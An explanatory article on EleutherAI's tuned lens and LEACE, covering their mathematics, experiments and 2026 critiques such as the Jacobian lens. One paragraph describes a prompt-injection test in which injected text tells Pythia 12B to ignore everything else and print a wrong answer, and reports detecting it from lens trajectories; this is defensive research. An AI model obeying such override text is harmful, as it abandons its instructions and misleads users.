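# The tuned lens and LEACE: EleutherAI's methods for decoding and erasing information inside language models

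## What EleutherAI published, and the ideas it built on

The tuned lens and LEACE are methods from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks. Both work with the vectors that a language model computes as it predicts the next word of a text. The tuned lens converts a vector from any intermediate stage of this computation into a next-word prediction. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, changes the vectors as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can recover a chosen property from them, such as the gender of the person a text describes. Both methods appeared in 2023 with Nora Belrose, EleutherAI's head of interpretability, as first author.

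EleutherAI describes itself as a non-profit research institute with 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and external collaborators. It releases language models in full, including the Pythia family, which comes with copies saved during training. Open models matter for this kind of work because both methods need a model's internal vectors, which someone who can only send the model questions over the internet can't see.

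### The publication record

The tuned lens came first, in the arXiv preprint *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). Its eight authors were Nora Belrose, Igor Ostrovsky, Lev McKinney, Zach Furman, Logan Smith, Danny Halawi, Stella Biderman and Jacob Steinhardt. Six gave EleutherAI as an affiliation; McKinney was at the University of Toronto and Steinhardt at UC Berkeley. Belrose and McKinney also listed FAR AI, a safety research organisation. FAR AI's page *Nora Belrose* dates the paper to 14 March 2023. The paper comes with a code library, which Biderman's *tuned-lens Library* page on EleutherAI's site lists under a different GitHub account from the one in the paper.

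LEACE followed as a preprint in June 2023 and appeared later that year in the main track of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) was written by Belrose and David Schneider-Joseph of EleutherAI, Shauli Ravfogel of Bar-Ilan University, Ryan Cotterell of ETH Zürich, Edward Raff of Booz Allen Hamilton, and Biderman again. It reports better results than the two earlier erasure methods that LEACE competes with. Ravfogel was the first author of both methods and Cotterell had worked on one, so they had little reason to run them badly in the comparison. This paper too has a code library, and EleutherAI's site carries a short entry, *LEACE*, that is essentially the abstract.

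Three technical posts on EleutherAI's blog then extended LEACE. The first, *Diff-in-Means Concept Editing is Worst-Case Optimal*, concerns the difference in means, which is the vector from the average of one class to the average of the other. The second covers Oracle LEACE, a variant for cases where the correct label is available for every input. The third derives Free Form LEACE, which lifts a restriction on the shape of the edit. Each later post refers to the one before it, which establishes their order. The first post cites as recent work Mallen and Belrose (2023), *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, a preprint dated 2 December 2023, so the series is unlikely to have begun before that month. All three posts refer to LEACE as "our paper", which ties them to the LEACE group but not to Belrose in particular.

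The formula for Oracle LEACE and its proof had already appeared in an appendix to the conference paper. The blog post added a simpler form for two-class concepts and a warning about when not to use it. The blog seems to have no similar follow-up on the tuned lens. None of its six posts labeled as announcements is about the tuned lens, although one, from April 2023, deals with interpretability. The paper and the library are therefore the main sources on the tuned lens.

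### Hidden states, the unembedding and linear probes

These models are transformers, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer reads a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The model's vocabulary is the list of possible tokens, which has about 50,000 entries for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and over 250,000 for the multilingual model BLOOM.

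Inside the model each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the vector that it receives. It computes an update and adds it:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state, the model's vector for one token position at layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is the layer's computation. The update also depends on the hidden states at earlier positions, which is how the model takes context into account, but the notation omits them. A hidden state is thus the sum of the starting vector and every update so far.

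After the last layer, the model applies a normalization called LayerNorm, which shifts and rescales the vector so that its entries have a standard mean and spread. It then multiplies the result by the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives one score, or logit, per token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Belrose and colleagues restrict their analysis mainly to transformers that normalize at the start of each layer, because the running sum is cleanest in that design, which is also by far the more common one among leading models.

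Each layer only adds a correction to the hidden state, so the hidden state may already hold a provisional prediction at every depth, which the layers refine step by step. Researchers call this hypothesis iterative inference. The additive structure does not guarantee it, because training rewards the model only for its final output, and the intermediate sums could take any form that later layers can use.

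The older way to find out what hidden states contain is the linear probe. A researcher freezes the model, runs many texts through it, collects the hidden states, and labels each one with a property, such as whether the token is a noun or a verb. The researcher then fits a linear classifier, a function of the form $b + Wx$, to predict the label from the hidden state. If the classifier does well on new texts, the hidden states contain the property in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio trained linear probes on the intermediate layers of image classifiers in 2016, and later work used them to study grammar in language models.

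A well-known weakness of probes is that a successful one proves that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Because researchers train probes on outside labels, a probe may pick up a feature that plays no part in the model's own predictions. The tuned lens and LEACE are both partly responses to this problem, and they take opposite approaches. The tuned lens is a probe trained to match the model's own final prediction, so learning more than the model has learned would not improve the match. LEACE removes information from the hidden states so that researchers can see how the model's behaviour changes.

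### The logit lens

The direct ancestor of the tuned lens is the logit lens, which a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, described in 2020. It requires no training whatever. Because the hidden state is a running sum, one can write the model's final scores in terms of the hidden state at any layer $\ell$ plus all the updates still to come:

$$\text{logits} = \text{LayerNorm}\Big[h_\ell + \sum_{\ell' \ge \ell} F_{\ell'}(h_{\ell'})\Big]\, W_U$$

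The logit lens deletes the sum:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\, W_U$$

The logit lens applies the model's final normalization and unembedding to an intermediate hidden state, which is equivalent to setting the updates from all the remaining layers to zero.

The effect shows up in a toy model whose hidden states have only two entries, where the first is the score for "Paris" and the second is the score for "London", ignoring normalization. Halfway through the model, the hidden state is (2, 1), so the logit lens gives "Paris", by 2 to 1. The remaining layers add (−1, 3) in total, so the final state is (1, 4) and the model answers "London", by 4 to 1. On the iterative view, the model's provisional answer at the halfway point really was "Paris", and later layers changed it.

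The technique was attractive because its results on GPT-2 looked sensible. According to Belrose and colleagues, nostalgebraist found that the decoded predictions converged roughly monotonically on the final answer from layer to layer. Halawi, who later worked on the tuned lens paper, used the method with colleagues to study how models process worked examples in a prompt, and several groups used the same decoding to interpret a model's weights directly.

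Reading "Paris" as a provisional answer assumes that the numbers mean the same thing in the middle layers as in the last one. If the later layers always add some constant vector, or rotate the vectors into a different arrangement, the unembedding will decode the earlier state incorrectly, and "Paris" may be an artefact. The logit lens gives poor results on several model families released after GPT-2, and the tuned lens is an attempt to fix it by learning a correction for each layer. Belrose and colleagues note that Din and colleagues proposed a relatively similar method at the same time. Earlier techniques for getting predictions out of intermediate layers required changes to how the model is trained, so they can't be used to study a model that has already been trained.

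### Concept erasure before LEACE

Concept erasure means editing vectors so that a chosen property can no longer be read from them. People have wanted it for two different reasons.

One reason to erase a concept from a model is fairness. A company that sorts job applications with a language model may not want the applicant's gender to influence the result. Deleting names and pronouns from the text removes only some of the information about gender, since hobbies, schools and turns of phrase also correlate with it and the model can pick up on them. Erasure instead changes the model's internal vectors, where all these cues have already been combined. Under popular definitions of fairness in machine learning, a protected attribute must have no causal effect on a prediction, and a classifier that receives no information about the attribute would meet this requirement.

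The other reason is to test whether a model uses a concept, which a probe cannot establish. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues called one version of this test amnesic probing. They removed a property such as part of speech from a model's hidden states, let the computation continue, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. A large drop suggests that the model relied on the property.

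Any edit to the hidden states does some damage, however. An eraser that removes a good deal of unrelated information along with part of speech will cause a large drop in performance even in a model that never used part of speech. The experiment is therefore informative only if the edit is small, which explains why LEACE has "least squares" in its name.

Belrose and colleagues give a more general argument for erasure in the LEACE paper. They concede that what it means for a model to use a concept is often vague, but argue that if a model does use one, its outputs must carry information about it. An output cannot carry more of that information than the hidden states from which the model computes it. Removing the information from the hidden states therefore stops the model from using the concept, without anyone having to retrain the model or inspect its parameters.

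Removing all the information in this strict sense is very hard, so Belrose and colleagues use a weaker standard based on what a given family of classifiers can extract. If no classifier in the family predicts the concept better than a constant guess does, the vectors "guard" the concept against that family, a term taken from earlier work by Ravfogel and others. Concluding that a model does not use a guarded concept also requires assuming that the family is expressive enough compared with the model that will process the vectors. LEACE guards against linear classifiers, but the layers of a transformer are not linear and might recover what a linear classifier cannot. The paper argues that nonlinear erasure may not be necessary because, according to other interpretability research, networks can be usefully described as encoding features in linear subspaces. This is a reasonable assumption, but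 it has to be tested empirically because the mathematics of LEACE does not settle it.

Two earlier methods aimed at the same linear standard. Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, which Ravfogel and colleagues published in 2020, trains a linear probe to predict the concept, projects the vectors to remove the direction the probe used, and repeats with a new probe. It repeats because a single projection can leave much of the concept in place. Suppose that the vectors for men and women differ on average in two entries, and that the second entry is much noisier than the first. The first probe will rely mostly on the first entry, so projecting its direction away leaves most of the difference in the second entry for the next probe to use. Each round removes another dimension from the vectors, along with whatever else that dimension encoded.

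RLACE, a later method by Ravfogel, Cotterell and others, trains a projection and a linear classifier against each other. Gradient descent adjusts the classifier to predict the concept from the projected vectors, and adjusts the projection to make the classifier fail. If training converges well, the projection removes few dimensions, and even the best available linear classifier can't predict the concept from what remains.

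LEACE needs neither the succession of probes nor the adversarial training, because it computes its edit in one step from the averages and covariances of labelled data. A reply to the LessWrong post *LEAst-squares Concept Erasure (LEACE)* points out that the method isn't specific to deep learning, and adds that its ability to steer a network in real-world settings still needed work. INLP is still used for comparison. *C$^2$U in RAG* (2026), a paper on removing concepts from systems that retrieve documents before they answer, uses both INLP and LEACE as baselines and fits them on the same 400 labelled examples for each unit of the evaluation.

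## The tuned lens: decoding a model's intermediate layers

### Where the logit lens fails

The logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, but in 2021 nostalgebraist found that it extracts nothing useful from GPT-Neo, a later family of open models. Keeping the model's last layer in the calculation, so that the lens skips only the layers in between, helped a little, but the lens still gives no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. Belrose and colleagues found similar problems in BLOOM and in OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half the layers of both models, the lens's top prediction is often the input token itself, which is seldom a plausible next word.

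The lens has a subtler fault in layers where its output looks sensible. If it were unbiased, the probability it gives each word, averaged over every position in a large body of text, would match the average from the model's final output. Belrose and colleagues measured the disagreement with KL divergence, which expresses in bits how far one probability distribution is from another. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. Four bits means that the lens's average probabilities are typically too low by a factor of 16 for words to which the model gives high probability. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, although one model is 75 times the size of the other.

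This bias weakens the case for treating the layers as a series of provisional answers. A rational agent can't predict which way its beliefs will move, because if it could, it would change them now. But anyone who knew the logit lens's bias could bet against its early predictions and make money indefinitely. Some of the apparent change in the predictions from layer to layer is therefore only the bias shrinking.

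### Building the correction

The logit lens replaces all the updates still to come with zero, and zero is an arbitrary choice. If the remaining layers of the toy "Paris" and "London" model add roughly (−1, 3) to every text, the sensible stand-in for the missing updates is that usual value, which turns (2, 1) into (1, 4) and "Paris" into "London". The first change is therefore to add a learned constant vector $b_\ell$ for each layer $\ell$:

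$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

A constant can't help if the layers also arrange information differently. Belrose and colleagues looked for this in Pythia 12B by comparing the covariance matrices of its layers, which record how much each entry of the hidden state varies and which entries vary together. An early layer introduces two entries with such high variance that they dominate everything else. With those two removed, the covariances still drift apart steadily as the distance between layers grows, and there is often a sharp change at the final layer, the one whose arrangement the unembedding expects. The second change is a learned matrix $A_\ell$ that converts one arrangement into the other:

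$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Training starts with $A_\ell$ as the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, so the tuned lens starts out identical to the logit lens and changes only where that improves the fit. Training does not change the model's unembedding. Alain and Bengio's probes for image classifiers learned a new output matrix at every layer, but in a language model each of these matrices would need a column for every token in the vocabulary. Belrose and colleagues found that learning new matrices took considerably longer than reusing the unembedding and often gave worse predictions.

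The training objective is to bring the lens's output as close as possible to the model's own final output $p$:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(p \,\|\, \text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)\big]$$

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output rather than the true labels, so it gains nothing by learning information that the model lacks. If the model wrongly gives "London" a probability of 80%, a lens that gives "Paris" the higher probability gets a worse score than one that matches the model. But the lens can still learn to predict from an early layer a result that the model computes only in later layers.

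Training takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens in total. A full set of lenses for one model takes under an hour to train on a single machine with eight A40 GPUs. Belrose and colleagues also released trained lenses for the most common open models.

### The 2023 experiments

On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much lower perplexity and considerably less bias than the logit lens. Perplexity measures how badly a distribution predicts text, and is roughly the number of equally likely words that would give the same uncertainty. Both improvements are expected because the tuned lens is trained and the logit lens is not, so experiments that test something the training did not directly optimize are more informative.

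In one such experiment, Belrose and colleagues applied a lens trained only on Meta's LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by fine-tuning LLaMA on conversations. The lens used Vicuna's unembedding. On general text, its divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte greater than that of a lens trained on Vicuna, and on a set of chat conversations there was no significant difference. Fine-tuning had evidently changed the layout of the hidden states very little, and researchers can often reuse a lens instead of training another.

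Belrose and colleagues devised causal basis extraction to test whether the lens relies on the same features as the model. The procedure searches for the direction in the hidden state whose removal most changes the lens's output, then repeats the search among directions at right angles to those already found. Removing a direction means setting the hidden state's component along it to the average over the dataset. The researchers then removed each direction from the model's own hidden states, ran the remaining layers, and measured how much the final output changed.

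At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. If the lens relied on irrelevant features, we would expect some directions to influence it strongly and the model only weakly, but none did. A second test, on Pythia 160M, replaced the values along the ten most influential directions with values from another text and checked whether the lens's and the model's outputs shifted towards the same words. The agreement was somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. These are good results about which directions matter, but they don't establish whether the model has already computed the word that the lens decodes from them.

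Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to show that when a prompt contains wrongly labelled examples, a model's early layers often give better answers than its last one. The tuned lens paper used its own method to reproduce this result on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the logit lens doesn't work. On a task about the meaning of sentence pairs, accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer.

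The tuned lens can also be used to estimate how hard a question is for a model. The measure is prediction depth, the number of layers after which the top prediction stops changing. Belrose and colleagues used 143 copies of Pythia 12B saved during training to compare each question's prediction depth with the point in training at which the model settled on its answer. Questions that the model learned late also tended to need more layers. The correlation was positive on all 11 tasks reported, from 0.16 to 0.66, and higher than with the logit lens on 8 of them. On a task about duplicate questions, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens.

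Prompt injections leave a trace in a model's hidden states, but the tuned lens isn't needed to find it. A prompt injection is text that tries to override a model's instructions. In the experiment, it told Pythia 12B to ignore everything else and print a particular wrong answer. The researchers used the tuned lens to record the log probability of each possible answer at every layer, then gave these trajectories to standard outlier detectors fitted only on normal prompts. Detection was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks. A simpler baseline, which measures how unusual the middle layer's hidden state is without decoding it, was perfect on the same five. The tuned lens did better only on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and did clearly worse on two other tasks.

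### The Jacobian lens and the missing steps

The main criticism of the tuned lens came in 2026 from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a competitor, the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each entry of one vector shifts in response to a tiny nudge to each entry of another, and here it links the hidden state at one layer to the final hidden states at the same position and all later ones. The Jacobian lens averages this matrix over positions and a thousand ordinary prompts, multiplies a hidden state by the average, and then applies the model's normalization and unembedding as usual:

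$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right] \quad (t' \ge t), \qquad \text{JacobianLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

It has the same form as the tuned lens without the constant, but $A_\ell$ comes from fitting the lens to the model's outputs, whereas $J_\ell$ comes from measuring what a change in the hidden state would cause.

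Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote six sets of prompts that require the model to compute a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and checked how high each lens ranked that concept. The Jacobian lens did best on all six, and the tuned lens did worst. But the tuned lens predicted the model's next token best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens predicted it worst through most of the network.

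One example from Gurnee and colleagues shows how both results can hold. The model must work out that the prompt is about Mars before it can answer "red". In the Jacobian lens, the top word changes from "color" to "Mars" to "red" as depth increases. The logit lens also gives "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 (layers are numbered by percentage of depth) it produces fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens gives "red" from layer 38 onward. "Mars" appears further down its list at some layers, but a reader who looked only at the top word would conclude that the model had gone straight to the answer.

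The training objective explains this. The lens is trained to match the model's final outputs, so it learns what the model usually ends up predicting from a given hidden state. If the state contains signs of Mars and signs that the answer will be a color, the answer is usually "red", and a lens that outputs "red" scores better than one that outputs "Mars". The lens therefore picks up conclusions that merely correlate with what the hidden state contains, including those that later layers have yet to draw. The Jacobian instead measures which words become more likely if the Mars component grows very slightly in an arbitrary context. Such a small change does not set off the further processing that a strong "Mars" signal would, and averaging over unrelated prompts dilutes effects specific to any one of them.

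A defender of the tuned lens can reply that Belrose and colleagues built it to show latent predictions, meaning the model's best guess at the next token given the work done so far. They didn't promise a list of intermediate steps. The tuned lens shows latent predictions better than either rival, but the six sets of prompts were bound to count against it because the target concept was by design never the next token. On two of the sets it recovered almost nothing, but there the next token at the position in question was a period or a line break, and a lens that correctly predicts either one will rank the hidden concept low. Gurnee and colleagues also chose the tests and invented the method that won.

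The reply is fair, but it gives up part of the original case for the method. Belrose and colleagues presented the sequence of predictions as a view of how the model refines its answer from layer to layer. Gurnee and colleagues have evidence that the model computes in a different order. On prompts that require two steps of factual recall, they swapped the hidden state's component for the intermediate concept with the component for an alternative, and the answer often changed to match. This swap took effect about 17 percentage points of depth earlier than swapping the answer itself, so the model seems to use the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer. An early "red" from the tuned lens is therefore better understood as the lens's prediction of the answer than as a guess the model has already made.

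Outside attempts to reproduce the Jacobian lens have had mixed results. It worked on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from China. On GPT-2 small it did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested, and on GPT-2 medium it did better at no more than one of 23. Most of that failure is unsurprising, since the test was whether the lens could recover the model's next token, which Gurnee and colleagues found to be its weak point, and the logit lens works best on GPT-2. Those reasons less easily explain why the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead. The experiment did not include the tuned lens, so it doesn't show how the two compare, but it suggests that the Jacobian lens may not work well on small, old models.

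### Other tests in 2026

The best independent support for the tuned lens comes from Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*. They used the lens to study multiple-choice questions and found that the model first moves the permitted answers (A, B, C and D) to the top of its ranking and chooses among them only in later layers. To check this without the lens, they took Pythia 6.9B while it was answering a multiple-choice question and replaced its hidden state at one layer with the hidden state from a different task, in which the permitted answers were "positive" and "negative". When they did this at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, but when they did it beyond a certain depth, it answered "positive" or "negative". This depth closely matched the depth at which the tuned lens had shown the permitted answers reaching the top, so in this case, at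 least, the lens correctly showed what was happening in the model's middle layers.

Their finding about the earliest layers is less certain. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions are among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with 33% of the final predictions. Gupta and colleagues infer that the model begins with statistical guesses. But a lens that got no information from its input would also predict mostly common words, because it would minimize its training loss by always outputting the model's average prediction, which common words dominate. Gurnee and colleagues found something close to this in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, where the matrix $A_\ell$ was effectively the identity and the tuned lens's whole advantage over the logit lens came from the constant $b_\ell$. The frequent words may therefore come from the lens rather than the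 model. Gupta and colleagues ablated the lens and believe the results confirm that the early layers do hold this information. The question remains open, partly because the two studies used different models.

In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) found that a learned map raised decoding accuracy in the middle layers from 0.05–0.08 to 0.30–0.36, a four- to sevenfold gain. The model was small, with 125 million parameters, and unusual, because Oskin had designed its internal units to be readable. Given the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", it predicts "worst". With the tuned lens, "worst" appears among the words that layer 3 promotes and "opposite" among those that layer 5 promotes, while the logit lens shows nothing relevant before layer 9. "Opposite" seems to be an intermediate step of the kind the tuned lens is supposed to miss, but Oskin decoded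 the update that each layer adds, not the whole hidden state. The comparison also favors the tuned lens, because Oskin chose the position in the text where its output was most relevant but used only the final position for the logit lens.

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a negative result for the tuned lens, but it tested a much weaker version, so the result is limited evidence about the original. The study concerns function vectors, which are directions that make a model carry out a task, such as naming a country's capital, when a researcher adds them to its hidden states. In 14 combinations of task and model, the vector worked although the logit lens could not find the correct answer at any layer. The weaker tuned lens found it in only one of them. Its matrix was diagonal, so it could rescale each entry of the hidden state but not mix entries, and Nadaf trained it to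 reproduce the final hidden state rather than the final prediction.

Another difficulty is that Nadaf applied the lenses to prompts without the function vector. In the most striking case, Llama 3.1 8B named capitals with 88% accuracy when steered, but the answer was among the logit lens's top ten tokens at most 5.6% of the time. That 5.6% came at the last layer, where the logit lens reproduces the model's output. So without steering, the model was hardly ever about to give the answer Nadaf was looking for, and a lens that matches the model's output shouldn't show it.

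The tuned lens fails more clearly on images. Many systems that describe pictures convert patches of an image into vectors and feed these to a language model as if they were words. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) trained tuned lenses for four pairings of a language model with an image encoder. They counted a patch as interpretable if GPT-5 judged that a lens's top five words described it. The share of interpretable patches rose from 7.1% with the logit lens to 8.9% with the tuned lens in one pairing and fell in the other three, most steeply from 34.3% to 25.2%. Their own method, which finds the most similar hidden states in a large store of captions, reached 62% to 77% on the same pairings.

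Krojer and colleagues trained each lens on only about 1.15 million image tokens, a small fraction of what the original recipe uses, and more data might have helped. But a tuned lens learns to match the model's final output, which may not be meaningful in the middle of an image. These models learn to predict the words of a caption, and their training doesn't reward sensible next-token predictions at image tokens.

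## LEACE: the mathematics of erasing a concept

### Equal means and linear guardedness

Suppose that each vector $x$, such as a hidden state, has a class label $z$. The vectors linearly guard the label if no linear predictor $b + Wx$ predicts it better than a constant guess. LEACE is based on a theorem, proved by Belrose and colleagues, that this happens exactly when every class has the same mean vector. Anyone can check this condition by computing the mean of each class.

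"Better" here means a lower loss, which is a measure of a predictor's error, and the theorem covers every convex loss. With a convex loss, the loss of the average of several predictions is never higher than the average of their losses. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is convex.

Suppose the class means are equal. Because the loss is convex, a predictor's average loss within any one class is at least the loss it would have if it always gave its average prediction for that class. For a linear predictor, that average is the prediction at the class mean. Since the classes share one mean, this prediction is the same for every class, and a constant predictor could give it too. So no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant predictor.

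For the other direction, start from the best constant predictor, whose weights $W$ are all zero, and see whether a small change in the weights would lower the loss. With cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to the weights for class $i$ is

$$\Pr(z = i)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[x] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid z = i]\big)$$

If any class mean differs from the overall mean, this slope is not zero, and a small step in the direction that reduces the loss gives a linear predictor with lower loss than the constant one. So if the concept is guarded, the class means must all be equal.

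Apart from its sign, the slope is the covariance between $x$ and an indicator that equals 1 for class $i$ and 0 otherwise. Equal means and zero covariance with the labels are therefore the same condition. The covariance version is more convenient for designing an eraser, because multiplying $x$ by a matrix $M$ also multiplies the covariance by $M$. An affine edit $Mx + b$ achieves guardedness exactly when $M$ sends to zero every direction that covaries with the labels. With two classes there is one such direction, the difference in means, and with $k$ classes there are at most $k-1$.

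When class means are equal, any linear predictor also gives every class the same average score, a version of the fairness condition called statistical parity. Equal means do not guarantee that accuracy falls to chance, because accuracy does not correspond to a convex loss. Suppose one class takes the values −1, −1 and 2, and the other takes 1, 1 and −2. Both means are zero, so logistic regression learns nothing, yet a hand-picked rule that guesses the class from the sign of the value is right four times out of six. EleutherAI writes in its posts that no linear classifier can do better than chance, which is true of loss but not always of accuracy.

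*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that, in practice, users estimate the averages from a sample, so guardedness holds on that sample but is not guaranteed on new data.

### The LEACE formula

Many matrices delete the right directions. The zero matrix does, but it deletes everything else as well. LEACE is the affine edit that deletes them with the smallest mean squared distance between the old vectors and the new ones. If $m$ is the overall mean and $S$ the covariance matrix of the vectors, the edit is

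$$r(x) = x - S^{1/2}\, Q\, S^{-1/2}(x - m)$$

The formula first centers the vector by subtracting $m$. Multiplying by $S^{-1/2}$ then whitens it, which means stretching and squeezing the space until the data vary equally in every direction. In this whitened space, the matrix $Q$ picks out the part of the vector that lies along the directions that covary with the labels. Multiplying by $S^{1/2}$ undoes the whitening, and subtracting the result from $x$ removes that part and leaves the rest alone. (If the data don't vary at all in some direction, $S$ has no inverse and a pseudoinverse takes its place.)

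For two classes with difference in means $d$, the formula reduces to

$$r(x) = x - d\,\frac{d^\top S^{-1}(x - m)}{d^\top S^{-1} d}$$

The fraction is a single number, so LEACE moves every vector along $d$, and the fraction determines how far. The weights in the numerator, $S^{-1}d$, are proportional to those of the linear probe that best predicts the label by least squares. LEACE uses this probe to measure how much of the concept a vector contains, but it moves the vector along the difference in means rather than along the probe's weights.

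An example from Belrose and colleagues, with the two coordinates swapped, is small enough to work by hand. Class 0 consists of the points (0, 1) and (−2, −1), class 1 of (2, 1) and (0, −1), and all four are equally likely. The class means are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so $d = (2, 0)$ and $m = (0, 0)$. The covariance matrix and its inverse are

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

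This gives $d^\top S^{-1}x = 2x_1 - 2x_2$ and $d^\top S^{-1}d = 4$, and therefore

$$r(x) = (x_1, x_2) - (2, 0)\,\frac{2x_1 - 2x_2}{4} = (x_2, x_2)$$

Each class now consists of (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Every point has moved by exactly 1, so the mean squared change is 1.

Geometrically, the original points are the corners of a parallelogram, and whitening turns it into a square with the two classes on opposite sides. Removing the direction from one side to the other flattens the square, so that each point of class 0 lands on a point of class 1. Unwhitening moves the two remaining points to (1, 1) and (−1, −1). LEACE equalizes only the class means. That is enough here to stop any classifier from telling the classes apart, but in most data the classes also differ in other ways.

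### Why the projection is slanted

Earlier work on linear erasure used orthogonal projections, which drop each point straight onto a line or plane at right angles to the deleted direction. In the example, an orthogonal projection deletes $d$ by sending $(x_1, x_2)$ to $(0, x_2)$. This guards the label just as well, but two points don't move and the other two move by 2, so the mean squared change is 2, twice LEACE's.

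The erasure constraint fixes only the direction the matrix deletes, not the subspace where the points land. Orthogonal projection takes each point to the nearest point of a given subspace, which was the argument for using it, but a different subspace can be closer to the data. In the example, both edits move points horizontally, along $d$. The orthogonal projection takes them to the vertical axis, while LEACE takes them to the diagonal line $x_1 = x_2$, which is closer to the data on average.

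Treating each coordinate separately shows why the diagonal is the best choice. The edit must replace $x_1$ with a linear combination of $x_1$ and $x_2$ that doesn't covary with the label. Since $x_1$ covaries with the label and $x_2$ doesn't, the replacement has to be a multiple of $x_2$. The orthogonal projection replaces $x_1$ with zero, which discards the information $x_2$ carries about $x_1$. LEACE uses the multiple of $x_2$ that best predicts $x_1$, which here is one. The general proof does the same for every coordinate. Because each coordinate is a separate problem, the same edit is best however one weights the coordinates.

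Orthogonal projection is optimal when there are no correlations to exploit. If the data have zero mean and are already white, $S$ drops out of the two-class formula and LEACE becomes an ordinary orthogonal projection along $d$. Steering changes a model's behaviour by editing its internal vectors along a chosen direction. *MidSteer* (2026), a paper on steering generative models, proves that under the same two conditions, steering that deletes a concept is a special case of LEACE. Hidden states seldom meet either condition without preprocessing.

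Unlike an orthogonal projection, a slanted projection can make some vectors longer, as when LEACE sends (0, 1) to (1, 1). When Belrose and colleagues first applied LEACE at one layer after another, the vectors in some models grew until the computation broke down. They fixed this by blending the LEACE matrix with an orthogonal projection whenever the edit would increase the total variance. Both matrices delete $d$, so any blend of them does too, and the guarantee still holds.

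The smallest edit can also damage a concept that someone wants to keep. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) analyzes two features whose directions overlap. If the cosine of the angle between them is $\rho$, deleting one by orthogonal projection leaves only $1 - \rho^2$ of the other's squared length, or 36% when $\rho$ is 0.8. Another linear map can delete the first and preserve the second exactly, but it must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which grows without limit as the directions converge. LEACE minimizes the total change, regardless of which other features matter. A variant called SPLINCE, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also analyzes, keeps linear guardedness but preserves the covariance between the vectors and the label of a task the user cares about.

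### Steering when the true concept is unknown

The difference in means is also useful for changing a concept instead of erasing it. Sam Marks and Max Tegmark had shown that adding multiples of this vector to a transformer's hidden states can change the model's behaviour, and EleutherAI's first post offers a theoretical explanation for this.

A researcher's labels may not match the concept that the model uses. If the concept is truth, for example, people may have labeled some common misconceptions as true. The post assumes that the model computes its concept from the hidden state $x$ as a linear score $\beta^\top x + \alpha$, where the researcher doesn't know $\beta$. It also assumes that this score predicts the researcher's labels at least a little better than any constant does.

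It follows that $\beta^\top d$ is positive. Otherwise the model's average score would be no higher for class 1 than for class 0, and by the earlier convexity argument, a constant would predict the labels at least as well. Conversely, any $\beta$ with $\beta^\top d > 0$ meets the assumption once the model's score is suitably rescaled and shifted. The assumption therefore restricts the direction of $\beta$ only to one side of the plane perpendicular to $d$.

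An additive edit replaces $x$ with $x + au$, where $u$ is a direction of length 1 and $a$ is a positive number. This changes the model's score by $a\beta^\top u$. If $u$ does not point along $d$, it has a component at right angles to $d$, and $\beta$ can have an arbitrarily large component pointing the opposite way. The edit can therefore push the score in the wrong direction by any amount, and only an edit along $d$ rules this out.

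In the four-point example, steering along the best probe's weights can move the model's score in the wrong direction. Those weights are proportional to (1, −1), because $x_1 - x_2$ is −1 for class 0 and 1 for class 1. Suppose the model's own weights are (1, 5), which the assumption allows. Adding (1, −1) to a hidden state then lowers the model's score by 4, while adding (1, 0), which points along $d$, raises it by 1.

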